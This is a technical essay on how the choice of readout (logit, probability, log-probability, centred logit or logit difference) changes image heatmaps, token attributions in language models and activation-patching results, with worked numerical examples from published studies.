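This explains a result from preliminary tests by Lerma and Lucas, who compared heatmaps from the logit, the probability and the log-probability on VGG19, another standard network. With few exceptions, the log-probability maps looked the same as the probability maps. In their illustrated example, the two maps differed barely visibly for Grad-CAM but clearly for RSI Grad-CAM. This variant adds up gradients over a series of pictures, as integrated gradients does. The target's probability changes along the series, so the fading factor changes too, and rescaling at the end can't undo it.

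### Logit maps can change while the predictions stay the same

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that we can add the same function of the image, $g(x)$, to every logit without changing the probabilities. This adds the gradient of $g$, which can be anything, to each logit's gradient. They conclude that one class's logit gradient means nothing on its own.

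Lerma and Lucas built such a network for *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They took a trained VGG19, added up the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit. In their example photographs, Grad-CAM on the logit then highlighted the top left corner, whether the target was a football, a maze or a dog. The predictions and the Grad-CAM maps computed from the probabilities didn't change.

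(By the formula above, Grad-CAM's averaging step should have spread the effect of the extra term over the whole map, so their implementation may differ from the standard one. The logit map would be wrong either way.)

Someone could upload a network altered like this to a public repository, and users would find it hard to notice because its outputs are the same as the original's. More training wouldn't remove the extra term, since the training loss depends only on the probabilities, which the term doesn't affect. For the same reason, a term like this could in principle arise by accident.

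It is unclear how often a large term shared by the logits affects a heatmap. Centring would have removed any such term, and it barely changed the heatmaps of the bird classifier that Eriksson and colleagues tested. This is reassuring, but they tested only one network on a few photographs.

Srinivas and Fleuret asked why logit gradients look sensible if they are free to be anything. They hypothesized that a classifier's logits contain a rough model of what each class's images look like, and that the gradients reflect this model. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They added a training term that improved the image model in one version and a term that damaged it in another.

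They then deleted the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least relevant, and measured how much accuracy remained. The version with the improved image model did better than the ordinary network, and the damaged one did worst. The order was the same when they used each version's gradients to explain the ordinary network. However, improving the image model lowered accuracy on intact images from 78.0% to 72.2%.

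If they are right, a logit heatmap can look convincing because it shows the features the network associates with a typical cat, which may not be the features that led it to classify the image as "cat" rather than "boxer". They advise against explaining classifiers with logit gradients.

They also show that gradients taken after the softmax can mislead. Adding a small wave, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the training loss (for one class, the negative log-probability) changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$, but can change its gradient by any amount if the wave oscillates fast enough. The gradient is also close to zero for confident predictions, so a little noise can swamp it.

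I think this second problem matters less for choosing a readout, because it comes from using gradients. If we instead covered part of the picture and measured how much the loss changed, the wave would alter the result by at most $2\epsilon$. A function added to every logit can be any size, and it would distort a covering test on the logit as well as the gradient.

### What the tests found

Cai used Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 to compare the readouts on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Each heatmap explained the class the network predicted. Cai also proposed and tested a combined score, the logit plus the log-probability, to keep the contrast with other classes without the fading.

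| Score explained | Average fall in probability when only the highlighted parts remain (lower is better) | Photographs whose probability rises when only those parts remain (higher is better) | Average fall when those parts are masked (higher is better) | Size and brightness of the map (lower is simpler) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 30.2% | 23.7% | 42.2% | 27.6 |
| Probability | 32.6% | 21.4% | 38.9% | 28.9 |
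| Logit plus log-probability | 18.7% | 33.9% | 51.9% | 38.7 |

Logit maps did slightly better than probability maps on five of the study's six measures, including all four shown here. This is a little surprising, because the first three measures use changes in probability, which might be expected to favour probability maps.

The combined score did much better on those three measures, but its heatmaps also highlighted more of the image. It is easier to preserve the prediction when more of the image is kept and easier to destroy it when more is masked. Cai warns that a fake heatmap highlighting nearly every pixel equally can get almost perfect scores on several such measures.

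Eriksson and colleagues got a result that favours the contrastive map. They kept only bird photographs where the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. On average, the most likely species had 71.2% of the top two's combined probability, and the second had 28.8%. When they blurred everything except the positive parts of the first species' Grad-CAM map, its share rose to 74.7% with the logit map and 85.8% with the contrastive map. Doing the same with the second species' map raised its share to 46.1% and 75.9%, respectively.

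The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Eriksson and colleagues chose photographs for which a second species was a serious candidate and measured how well each map separated the top two, which is what a contrastive map is for. Cai used every photograph, including many that presumably had only one plausible class.

Both studies also lack a ground truth, because nobody knows which pixels the network used. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) created one in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They added a pattern called a trigger to some training images and labelled those images with a fixed wrong class, so the network learned to predict that class whenever the trigger was present. A good heatmap for the wrong class should highlight the trigger.

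The planted rule made networks misclassify 100% of triggered images in CIFAR-10 (10 classes of small photographs) and in a set of German traffic signs, and 99.8% in ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images hardly fell, for example from 94.3% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues ranked the pixels with nine heatmap methods, replaced the top-ranked ones with pixels from the clean image, and checked how often the network still gave the wrong class. They also measured how much of the trigger the top-ranked pixels covered. They plotted the differences between logit and probability maps without printing the values, so only the directions are clear:

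| Type of method | Removing the wrong prediction | Locating the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and a relative | Probability tended to do better | No clear general preference reported |
| Plain gradients and relatives | Varied between datasets | Logit did better |
| Integrated gradients and relatives | Logit tended to do better | Logit did better |

Lerma and Lucas had recommended the opposite. They suggested the logit for Grad-CAM, because probability gradients vanish, and the probability for methods that add up gradients along a path, where vanishing is less of a problem. But their advice rested mainly on mathematical arguments, and for Grad-CAM, rescaling removes most of the fading.

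For integrated gradients, part of the explanation may be that the probability changes abruptly. If the log-odds of the wrong class rise steadily from −10 at the black picture to 30 at the real one, the probability climbs from 5% to 95% within about 15% of the path, or roughly 7 of the 50 steps that Yang and colleagues used. The probability's map would depend mostly on those few dim versions of the picture, whereas the logit's map would depend on gradients from the whole path.

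Yang and colleagues also found that the gap between logit and probability maps shrank as the number of classes grew, which they attribute to the softmax spreading probability over more classes. That explanation is hard to confirm because the three datasets also differ in image size, and the ImageNet experiments used a different network. Their final ranking of methods needs some caution too, because they describe the integration methods as explaining logits in the main text but probabilities in the appendix.

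### Do centred logits or class differences avoid both problems?

Adding the same term to every logit doesn't change centred logits or logit differences, so the alteration to VGG19 would not affect heatmaps of either quantity. These heatmaps also don't fade as the network's confidence approaches 100%. The two quantities differ in how they treat competing classes, as the next table shows for Grad-CAM maps before the ReLU.

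| Score explained | Grad-CAM map | Changes if all logits gain the same term? | Fades near certainty? | What happens to the boxer in the cat's map? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | $E_c$ | Yes | No | Stays |
| Centred logit | $E_c$ minus the average map | No | No | Mostly stays if there are many classes |
| Logit difference from boxer | $E_c - E_{\text{boxer}}$ | No | No | Removed if it supports "boxer" more |
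| Log-odds | $E_c$ minus the competitors' weighted average | No | No | Reduced according to the boxer's share |
| Log-probability | Log-odds map times $1-p_c$ | No | Yes | As for log-odds |
| Probability | Log-odds map times $p_c(1-p_c)$ | No | Yes | As for log-odds |
| Logit plus log-probability | $E_c$ plus the log-probability map | Yes | No | Partly reduced |

Centring the logits is an easy fix for someone who wants a logit map. With 1,000 classes, it removes a shared term and leaves the rest of the map nearly unchanged. If the centred and raw maps look different, the logits share a term that the raw map wrongly includes. Cai's combined score includes a raw logit, so a shared term can still affect it.

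The difference between two class scores is a suitable quantity to explain when the question names both classes, such as why the network chose "cat" rather than "boxer". *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) gives an early demonstration with a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class's score back through the network one layer at a time, produced the same heatmap whether the target was "zebra" or "elephant". Two contrastive versions of the method marked only the zebra when the target was "zebra".

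The log-odds are useful when no single competitor stands out. But a patch can still raise either contrastive score by suppressing a competitor. Showing $E_c$ and $E_k$ next to their difference would let readers see whether a patch supports the target or only suppresses a competitor.

The competitors can also be too similar to the target. ImageNet has separate classes for tiger cats, tabbies and Egyptian cats, and when a network's prediction is uncertain about the breed, most of the remaining probability will go to other cats. Their logit maps cover the same animal, so the log-odds map may keep only the markings that distinguish the breeds and lose most of the cat. That map reasonably explains why the network predicted "tiger cat" rather than "tabby", but a centred logit is better for showing where the cat is.

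## Which number should a token-level explanation of a language model add up to?

A token-level explanation gives each token in a prompt a score for how much it contributed to the model's answer. Many methods make these scores add up to the readout, so the choice of readout determines what quantity they divide among the tokens.

### Relevance propagation and its conservation rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the readout and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share, called relevance, among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

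$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting it to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$. If a neuron with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get 6 and 2. (Software usually adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

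Because this rule conserves total relevance, the relevances in every layer sum to the prediction's logit, ignoring bias terms, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). The token scores at the input therefore also sum to that logit.

LRP needs extra rules for transformers because each attention head has its own softmax, which sets how much the head copies from each earlier position. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares two versions of LRP. AttnLRP passes relevance back through these attention weights, while CP-LRP passes it only through the copied content.

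### What goes wrong with GPT-2's raw logits

In GPT-2 small, the raw logit of the target token is typically around −100, even when the model favours that token. The prediction depends only on differences between logits, but LRP has to divide the full −100 among the input tokens.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* reports that when LRP started from the raw logit, the relevances summed to a negative number on 99.5% of examples, and AttnLRP scored only 6% on a faithfulness test where a random ranking scores about 50%. A score that far below chance means the ranking was mostly reversed.

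Some made-up values for the prompt "Italy's capital is" show how this can happen:

| Token | Share of Rome's raw logit | Share of the average logit | Share of Rome's centred logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's | −60 | −64 | +4 |
| capital | −30 | −31 | +1 |
| is | −10 | −8 | −2 |
| Total | −100 | −103 | +3 |

The raw logit ranks "is" as the best evidence for Rome and "Italy's" as the worst. Subtracting the average logit reverses this order because it removes an offset that every token in the vocabulary shares, which accounts for almost all of the −100.

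The paper therefore started each target-dependent method from the centred logit, or from a logit difference when the task supplied a competing token. It then ran a token-flipping test on 300 sentences from the Pile, a large collection of text. This test replaces the prompt's token embeddings with zeros, one at a time, and records the target's probability at each step. If a method ranks the tokens well, the probability should fall quickly when the most relevant tokens are zeroed first and slowly when the least relevant are zeroed first. The score is the area between the two probability curves.

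| Method | Area between the curves | Sentences with a positive area |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK (the paper's own method) | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random ranking | −0.001 | 49% |

The original version of this test recorded the raw logit. The paper switched to the probability because a change in the raw logit may be mostly a shift shared by all the logits in the vocabulary, which the softmax cancels. It also kept only sentences where the model's top prediction was a word with a probability of at least 10%. Without this filter, two thirds of the targets would have been line breaks or punctuation, which become more likely as the prompt loses its content.

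AttnLRP's rise from 6% to 99% is strong evidence against using raw logits in GPT-2, but the test is much less informative about which method is best. Information Flow Routes almost tied for first place even though its scores don't depend on the target token. A method can evidently do well on this test by finding the words that matter to the model in general, without separating evidence for the target from evidence for competing tokens.

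### Why this token and not that one?

Contrastive explanations make that separation explicit. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) proposed explaining why a model predicted a target token instead of a chosen alternative, called the foil. They adapted three existing methods, two based on gradients and one on erasing tokens, to explain the target's output minus the foil's. Logits and log-probabilities give the same explanation because the normaliser cancels in the subtraction, but probabilities give a different one.

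"Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations" uses the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary explanations usually give the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from". A contrastive explanation of why GPT-2 predicts "barking" rather than "crying" highlights "dog", and one of why it predicts "barking" rather than "walking" highlights "stop".

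Yin and Neubig tested this on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". By the rules of grammar, an earlier word should determine the choice, in this case "Katherine". Contrastive scores generally ranked that word higher than ordinary scores did, and the ordinary scores didn't always beat random ones. But the test favours contrastive methods, since each pair already supplies a foil. It also depends on the model using the word that a grammarian would choose.

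They also asked 10 graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient-based explanation and 65.6% with its contrastive version. Using the contrastive version of the erasure method brought a similarly small gain, from 63.1% to 64.6%.

ALTI-Logit, from Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, builds a contrastive score from the direct logit contributions of attention heads:

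1. At each layer, split what the attention heads add to the target's logit according to the position they copied from.
2. Estimate how much of each original token is mixed into each position by that layer.
3. Multiply the two and add up over positions and layers.
4. Do the same for the foil, and subtract.

Suppose one position adds 10 to a logit and another adds 4. If the word "upon" makes up half of the first position's content and a quarter of the second's, its score is 5 + 1 = 6. The token scores add up to attention's direct contribution to the logit, not including the direct contributions of the feed-forward blocks.

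On grammatical pairs and the Mary-and-John task, ALTI-Logit ranked the expected word higher than the gradient and erasure methods did. Its advantage was clearest on subject–verb agreement, where the deciding word can be far from the verb. In "A report about the Impressionists has", it correctly identified "report" as the reason for "has" rather than "have".

### What the foil hides

For the same sentence, GPT-2 small gave "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1. The contrastive explanation accounts for that difference, but not for why almost 98% of the probability was on other words.

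Comparing the target with a foil also cancels any evidence that supports both. "From" needs a verb ending in "-ing" after it, which supports both "barking" and "crying", so it drops out of the comparison. It would matter a great deal if the foil were "bark", which lacks that ending.

Yin and Neubig used 10,000 common tokens as foils and grouped those with similar explanations, showing how much the evidence varies with the foil. When the target was "black", other colours formed one group and words such as "Asian" and "American" formed another. In a sentence about general relativity, the word "relativity" helped GPT-2 choose "black" over other colours, presumably because of black holes.

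As with heatmaps, explaining the centred logit or the log-odds avoids having to choose a single foil, because both average over many. But the average may hide that "dog" and "stop" rule out different words.

The Mary-and-John task has an obvious foil, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* used it to examine how each mention of John in "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" affects the choice of "John" over "Mary". In GPT-2 small, UNPACK gave the first mention an average of 22.2% of the total positive credit and the second 7.3%.

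The paper compared this with sentences in which no name repeats, such as one where Tom gives the book. The name in that position got 23.9% for predicting itself and 8.7% for predicting an unrelated name. So the second "John" supported "John" even less than its position alone would suggest. AttnLRP and CP-LRP also gave the second "John" less credit than the first.

The second mention's credit turned negative in three of five Pythia models, falling as low as −39.6% in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. In these three models, repeating John's name counts against "John", although the first mention still counts in favour. The logit difference alone can't show whether the second mention lowers John's logit or raises Mary's.

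### Stopping before the softmax or going through it

Layer-wise Target Propagation also explains a logit. It carries the target's unembedding vector backwards through the network, and a token's score is the dot product of the resulting vector with the token's embedding. Jantsch and colleagues give two reasons for stopping before the final softmax. The gradient through the softmax vanishes when the model is confident, and any approximation error made there would spread to every earlier layer because no linear path bypasses the softmax.

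Although the method misses competitor suppression, it did well at ranking prompt tokens. Jantsch and colleagues zeroed out either the top-ranked tokens or all the others in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the correct token's probability. Their total score rewards a large fall in the first case and a small one in the second:

| Task | Layer-wise Target Propagation | Best other method | Random |
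|---|---|---|---|
| Completing facts | 28.1 | 19.6 | 8.6 |
| Answering from a passage | 74.8 | 72.4 | 1.8 |
| Judging film reviews | 30.2 | 11.9 | 1.5 |

Explaining a logit can therefore work well even when the test measures probability.

*TPA* divides the target token's probability itself. It applies the unembedding matrix and the softmax to the residual stream after every step of the network, as if that state were the final one, and records how much the probability changed. These changes add up exactly to the final probability. The method then groups them by seven sources: the user's question, the retrieved documents, earlier parts of the answer, the current token, the feed-forward blocks, the initial embedding and the final layer normalisation.

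Shares that add up exactly aren't necessarily meaningful, since successive changes in any quantity add up to its final value. The normalisation's share is particularly hard to interpret. If normalising the residual stream halved the logits from 4, 2 and 0 to 2, 1 and 0, the normalisation's share for Rome would be −20 percentage points, even though it scaled all the logits equally. The seven shares are still useful for detecting answers that contradict their sources. On answers from Mistral-7B, a detector built on them had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.87, against 0.80 for the best alternative. But a high normalisation share on numbers signalled an unfaithful answer in Llama2-7B and a faithful one in Llama2-13B.

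Log-probability is the natural choice for explaining a whole response, because the log-probabilities of its tokens sum to the log-probability of the response. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by the logarithm of how many times more probable the response is when the model is given that token. These scores needn't sum to any particular total. For example, if a prompt contains the same fact twice, each mention may score near zero because the other is still there.

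*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead divides a measured difference in the response's log-probability among all the tokens. It runs the model on the original prompt and again with the tokens under study replaced by an end-of-sequence marker, keeping the response the same. An ordinary gradient describes only tiny changes, so DeltaTrace gives every operation in the network a slope that reproduces the full change between the two runs.

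For the final softmax, write $q_i$ and $p_i$ for token $i$'s probability in the masked and original runs, and $\Delta z_i$ for the change in its logit from the first to the second. The rise in the log-probability of a target $t$ is then

$$\log\frac{p_t}{q_t} = \Delta z_t - \frac{\sum_i m_i\,\Delta z_i}{\sum_i m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i-q_i}{\log(p_i/q_i)}$$

The weight $m_i$ is the logarithmic mean of the two probabilities. The rule is exact for changes of any size.

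Take the prompt "It isn't Paris. The capital of Italy is", and suppose the logits of Rome, Paris and London are 1, 3 and 0 with the prompt masked and 2, 1 and 0 with it in place. The probabilities go from 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042 to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The weights are then 0.313, 0.484 and 0.063, or 0.364, 0.563 and 0.073 after dividing by their sum. Rome's log-probability rises by

$$1 - \big(0.364 \times 1 + 0.563 \times (-2) + 0.073 \times 0\big) = 1.762$$

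which matches the change from −2.170 to −0.408. Of this, 0.636 comes from Rome's own logit and 1.126 from Paris's. The gradient at the original prompt would predict a total of only 0.824.

Now suppose that the first sentence only lowered Paris's logit and the second only raised Rome's. The readout decides which sentence gets more credit (for the centred logit, imagine a vocabulary of 50,000 in which only the three cities have noticeable probability):

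| Readout | Credit to "It isn't Paris." | Credit to "The capital of Italy is" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw or centred logit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit difference from Paris | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Log-odds | 1.74 | 1 | 2.74 |
| Log-probability | 1.13 | 0.64 | 1.76 |
| Probability | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The centred logit is the right quantity for finding where the prompt supports Rome, but one of the others is better for explaining why the model stopped favouring Paris.

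### The readout explained and the readout tested

Every test of an explanation involves choosing a second readout, which measures the effect of deleting tokens. It is easy to confuse with the first, the total that the token scores add up to.

| Method | What the scores divide | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, CP-LRP and UNPACK | Centred logit | Target's probability |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | Logit | Target's probability |
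| ALTI-Logit | Attention's part of a logit difference | Rank of the word that should decide |
| TPA | Probability | Detection of unfaithful answers |
| DeltaTrace | Change in the response's log-probability | Fall in the response's score, and recovery of known evidence |

The choice between logit, log-probability and probability can change the ranking of prompt tokens considerably. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) applied integrated gradients to 120 question answers generated by OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward "experts". The token rankings had a correlation of 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. As with image heatmaps, log-probability and probability can give different rankings because integrated gradients adds up gradients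 along a path.

Numerical error may also have lowered these correlations. As the method moved along the path, the model switched experts abruptly, and gradients don't capture these jumps. Even with 200 steps, the sum of the credits typically differed from the change in the logit by 47%.

The scores were still useful even though they missed the total. When Nguyen deleted the top-ranked tokens first, the ranking beat a random one on 91% of targets, and success was only weakly related to the size of the error. UNPACK is a clearer example. It limits how far positive and negative contributions can inflate each other when they nearly cancel, but this gives up exact conservation. Its rankings passed the flipping test on all 15 prompts with almost any limit, but on only 53% of them without one, about as often as chance.

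Nguyen argues that a test should measure the same score that the method explained. This is a fair way to check whether a method explains its chosen score, since a test on probability penalises a logit method for ignoring the suppression of competing tokens. But a matched test can miss a bad choice of score. Measuring the probability showed that AttnLRP's rankings in GPT-2 were upside down, but they might have passed a test on the raw logit, because they described what produced the logit of −100.

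DeltaTrace's deletion test closely resembles the method itself, because both replace tokens with the same marker and rescore the same response. DeltaTrace scored best on 10 of 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B, but this similarity may account for some of its advantage. Its results on finding known evidence are more convincing because they don't depend on a readout. When Liang and colleagues hid facts among distractors, DeltaTrace recovered more of the relevant text than six other methods on all six tasks. On the task that asked for eight facts at once, it found 13.6% of the evidence, compared with 7.7% for the runner-up, FlashTrace, but it did worse than FlashTrace on the deletion test.

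## Which activation-patching findings change with the metric?

In activation patching, the metric, or readout, is the number that measures how much a patch changed the output. Switching metrics usually leaves the most influential components ranked highest, but it can hide components that work against the answer. It also weakens a well-known claim about where models recall facts.

### How each metric scores a patch

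The clean run processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, whose answer $r$ is "Paris", and the corrupted run processes the Colosseum prompt, whose answer $r'$ is "Rome". The patched run repeats the corrupted run with one activation copied from the clean run. Zhang and Nanda compared three metrics for the size of the patch's effect. The subscripts cl, * and pt stand for the clean, corrupted and patched runs, and LD is the logit difference $z_r - z_{r'}$.

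| Metric | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|
| Probability | $P_{\text{pt}}(r) - P_*(r)$ |
| Normalised logit difference | $\dfrac{\text{LD}_{\text{pt}} - \text{LD}_*}{\text{LD}_{\text{cl}} - \text{LD}_*}$ |
| KL divergence | $D(P_{\text{cl}} \parallel P_*) - D(P_{\text{cl}} \parallel P_{\text{pt}})$ |

The normalised logit difference is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean value. The KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary:

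$$D(P_{\text{cl}} \parallel P) = \sum_i P_{\text{cl}}(i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{cl}}(i)}{P(i)}$$

Its effect therefore measures how much closer the patch brings the entire distribution to the clean one. On all three metrics, a negative score means the patch moved the output further from the clean run's output.

Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways to corrupt a prompt. Token replacement swaps the key words for similar ones, as in the Colosseum example. The other method keeps the words but adds random noise to their embeddings. A noised prompt doesn't imply any particular wrong answer, so they still computed the logit difference using the wrong answer from token replacement ("Rome" here).

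### Where does GPT-2 XL recall a fact?

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) used patching with noise to study how models complete prompts like the one about the Eiffel Tower. It proposed that the model recalls the fact in the feed-forward blocks of its middle layers, as it processes the last token of the subject.

Zhang and Nanda tested this on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, with 145 pairs of factual prompts. They patched the feed-forward blocks of five neighbouring layers at a time, at every token position. They then added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens:

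| Corruption | Ratio measured in probability | Ratio measured in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token replacement, the last subject token had more than four times the effect of the middle ones when measured by probability, but the effects were nearly equal when measured by logit difference. With noise, the middle tokens had the larger effect on the logit difference. The metrics differed in the same way at other window sizes and in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

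The softmax can produce a gap like this by itself. Suppose Rome is Paris's only serious competitor in the corrupted run and leads it by 4 logits. A patch at a middle token raises Paris's logit by 2, which takes its probability from 2% to 12%. A patch at the last token raises the logit by 4, which takes the probability from 2% to 50%. The second effect is twice the first in logit difference but almost five times as large in probability. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that probability gives overly sharp patching plots because it exaggerates effects near a threshold and shrinks them elsewhere.

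The logit difference seems to be a better measure of how much each position contributes, but it could overstate the middle tokens' contribution. Copying part of "Eiffel Tower" into the Colosseum prompt might only stop the model from recognising the Colosseum, which would lower Rome's logit without adding any information about Paris. Separate results for the two logits would show whether this happened, but Zhang and Nanda reported only the difference. The 0.77 is even harder to interpret, because nothing in a noised prompt suggests Rome.

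So the last subject token clearly matters in GPT-2 XL, but the evidence that recall is concentrated there depends heavily on measuring probability.

### How probability hides a harmful head

Wang and colleagues found a circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour) for the Mary-and-John task. It includes name-mover heads, which copy a name from earlier in the sentence and raise its logit. It also includes two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10 (numbered by layer, then by position within the layer), which lower the logit of the correct name.

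*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why a trained model has heads that lower the logit of the right answer, based on a study of head 10.7 on ordinary text. When earlier layers already predict a word that appeared earlier in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. This stops the model from copying too confidently, which helps on text in general even though it hurts when the copied name is correct. It also makes other heads look less important, because when a researcher removes a name mover, the negative head has less to suppress and so partly makes up for the loss.

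Zhang and Nanda tested whether patching would find the negative heads in GPT-2 small. They corrupted each sentence by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the natural ending. They then patched one attention head at a time over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. They detected both negative heads when they measured the effect with logit difference or KL divergence, but only head 10.7 when they used probability.

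The explanation is arithmetic:

1. In the corrupted run, the original answer, "Mary", had an average probability of 0.03. A probability can't fall below zero, so no patch could score lower than −0.03.
2. The average effect over all heads was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015. A harmful head therefore had to score below 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027.
3. Head 11.10 scored −0.022. It cut Mary's probability from about 3% to 0.8%, and still fell short.

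The test was much easier for helpful heads. To reach the upper threshold of 0.033, a helpful head had to raise Mary's probability from 3% to 6.3%, an increase of 0.8 in log-odds. A harmful head had to lower it from 3% to 0.3%, a decrease of 2.3 in log-odds, which is about three times as large a change. These calculations treat the averages as if they came from a single prompt.

How much further the probability can fall during patching depends on the corruption. Noise left Mary's probability at 0.13, and the probability metric detected both negative heads. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005 and the metric detected neither head. The logit difference could still detect both.

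Patching activations from the corrupted run into the clean run should help too, because the correct name had a probability of 0.48 in the clean run, which leaves plenty of room for a patch to raise or lower it. Zhang and Nanda tested only patches from clean to corrupted.

They also tried two other tasks. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 45. In the docstring task, a small four-layer model writes the documentation for a Python function and has to name the next argument. The table shows how many helpful and harmful heads they detected with token replacement. (For the docstring task, it counts heads at particular positions in the text.)

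| Task | Logit difference | KL divergence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, second "John" replaced | 5 helpful, 2 harmful | 5 helpful, 2 harmful | 5 helpful, 1 harmful |
| Mary and John, first two names replaced | 3 helpful, 2 harmful | 3 helpful, 0 harmful | 1 helpful, 0 harmful |
| Greater-than | 5 helpful, 0 harmful | 4 helpful, 1 harmful | 3 helpful, 0 harmful |
| Docstring | 7 helpful, 0 harmful | 3 helpful, 0 harmful | 2 helpful, 0 harmful |

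In these tests, probability missed some heads that the other two metrics detected, but every head it detected also appeared under both of them.

KL divergence missed both negative heads when the first two names were replaced. The explanation for probability doesn't apply to KL divergence, because a patch can increase the divergence without limit. Zhang and Nanda don't say why KL divergence missed these heads.

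A metric that detects more components isn't always better. For the greater-than task, the "logit difference" was the sum of the logits for all years above the starting year minus the sum for all years below it. If the starting year is 45, there are 54 two-digit numbers above it and 45 below it, so a component that adds 1 to every logit adds 9 to the metric without changing the prediction. Subtracting averages instead of sums would prevent this. KL divergence detected four helpful heads, all of which earlier studies had also found. Only the logit difference detected a fifth, which Zhang and Nanda don't list among the heads those studies found.

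### Dividing by a tiny probability

A small corrupted-run probability can also make an effect look too large. Stolfo and colleagues (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models using Causal Mediation Analysis*, patched GPT-J on simple sums. Their metric averaged two proportional changes, one for the right answer and one for the wrong answer:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P_{\text{pt}}(r)-P_*(r)}{P_*(r)}+\frac{P_*(r')-P_{\text{pt}}(r')}{P_{\text{pt}}(r')}\right]$$

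Zhang and Nanda reproduced the extremely sharp peak that this metric gives across the layers. They traced it to the first denominator, the right answer's probability before patching, which is usually tiny after token replacement. If patching one layer raises that probability from 0.1% to 1% and patching another raises it to 5%, the first fraction is 9 for one layer and 49 for the other, while the log-probability rises by 2.3 and 3.9. The peak was much less pronounced when they corrupted the input with noise instead, which left the right answer with a larger probability.

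### Damage can look like recovery

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several metrics, since this takes little extra work, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree, because they consider it the more natural unit. They illustrate the alternatives with GPT-2 medium and the Eiffel Tower prompt. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference appears as a jump in the probability of "Paris". The log-probability hardly changes after that layer, even though the logit difference keeps growing. The rank of "Paris" among all tokens jumps around layer 15, when its logit rises above those of the last few tokens ranked ahead of it, but doesn't reflect the other changes.

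The logit difference can rise simply because a patch has damaged the model and lowered the wrong answer's logit. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* shows how large this error can be. In the Mary-and-John task, the logit difference is about $+x$ in the clean run and $-x$ in the corrupted run. Setting every logit to zero makes the difference zero, halfway between them, so the normalised score is 0.5. A patch that destroyed the entire output would therefore appear to recover half of the behaviour.

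Nanda adds that the log-probability can also mislead, since lowering a dominant wrong answer raises every other token. Suppose that the corrupted run gives Rome a logit of 20 and every other token in a vocabulary of 50,000 a logit of 0, while the clean run does the same for Paris. One patch adds 10 to Paris's logit, and another sets all logits to zero:

| Metric | Patch that adds 10 to Paris | Patch that sets all logits to zero |
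|---|---|---|
| Normalised logit difference, Paris against Rome | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Rise in log-probability of Paris | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| KL divergence effect | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Probability of Paris after the patch | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| Change in Paris's logit minus Berlin's | 10 | 0 |

The destructive patch scores twice as high as the helpful one on the usual logit difference, and almost as high on log-probability and KL divergence. Probability is close to zero for both. Only the comparison with Berlin separates them clearly, and Nanda suggests that a difference of this kind might be the most principled choice. Berlin can serve as a fixed reference because it is a plausible city that neither prompt favours.

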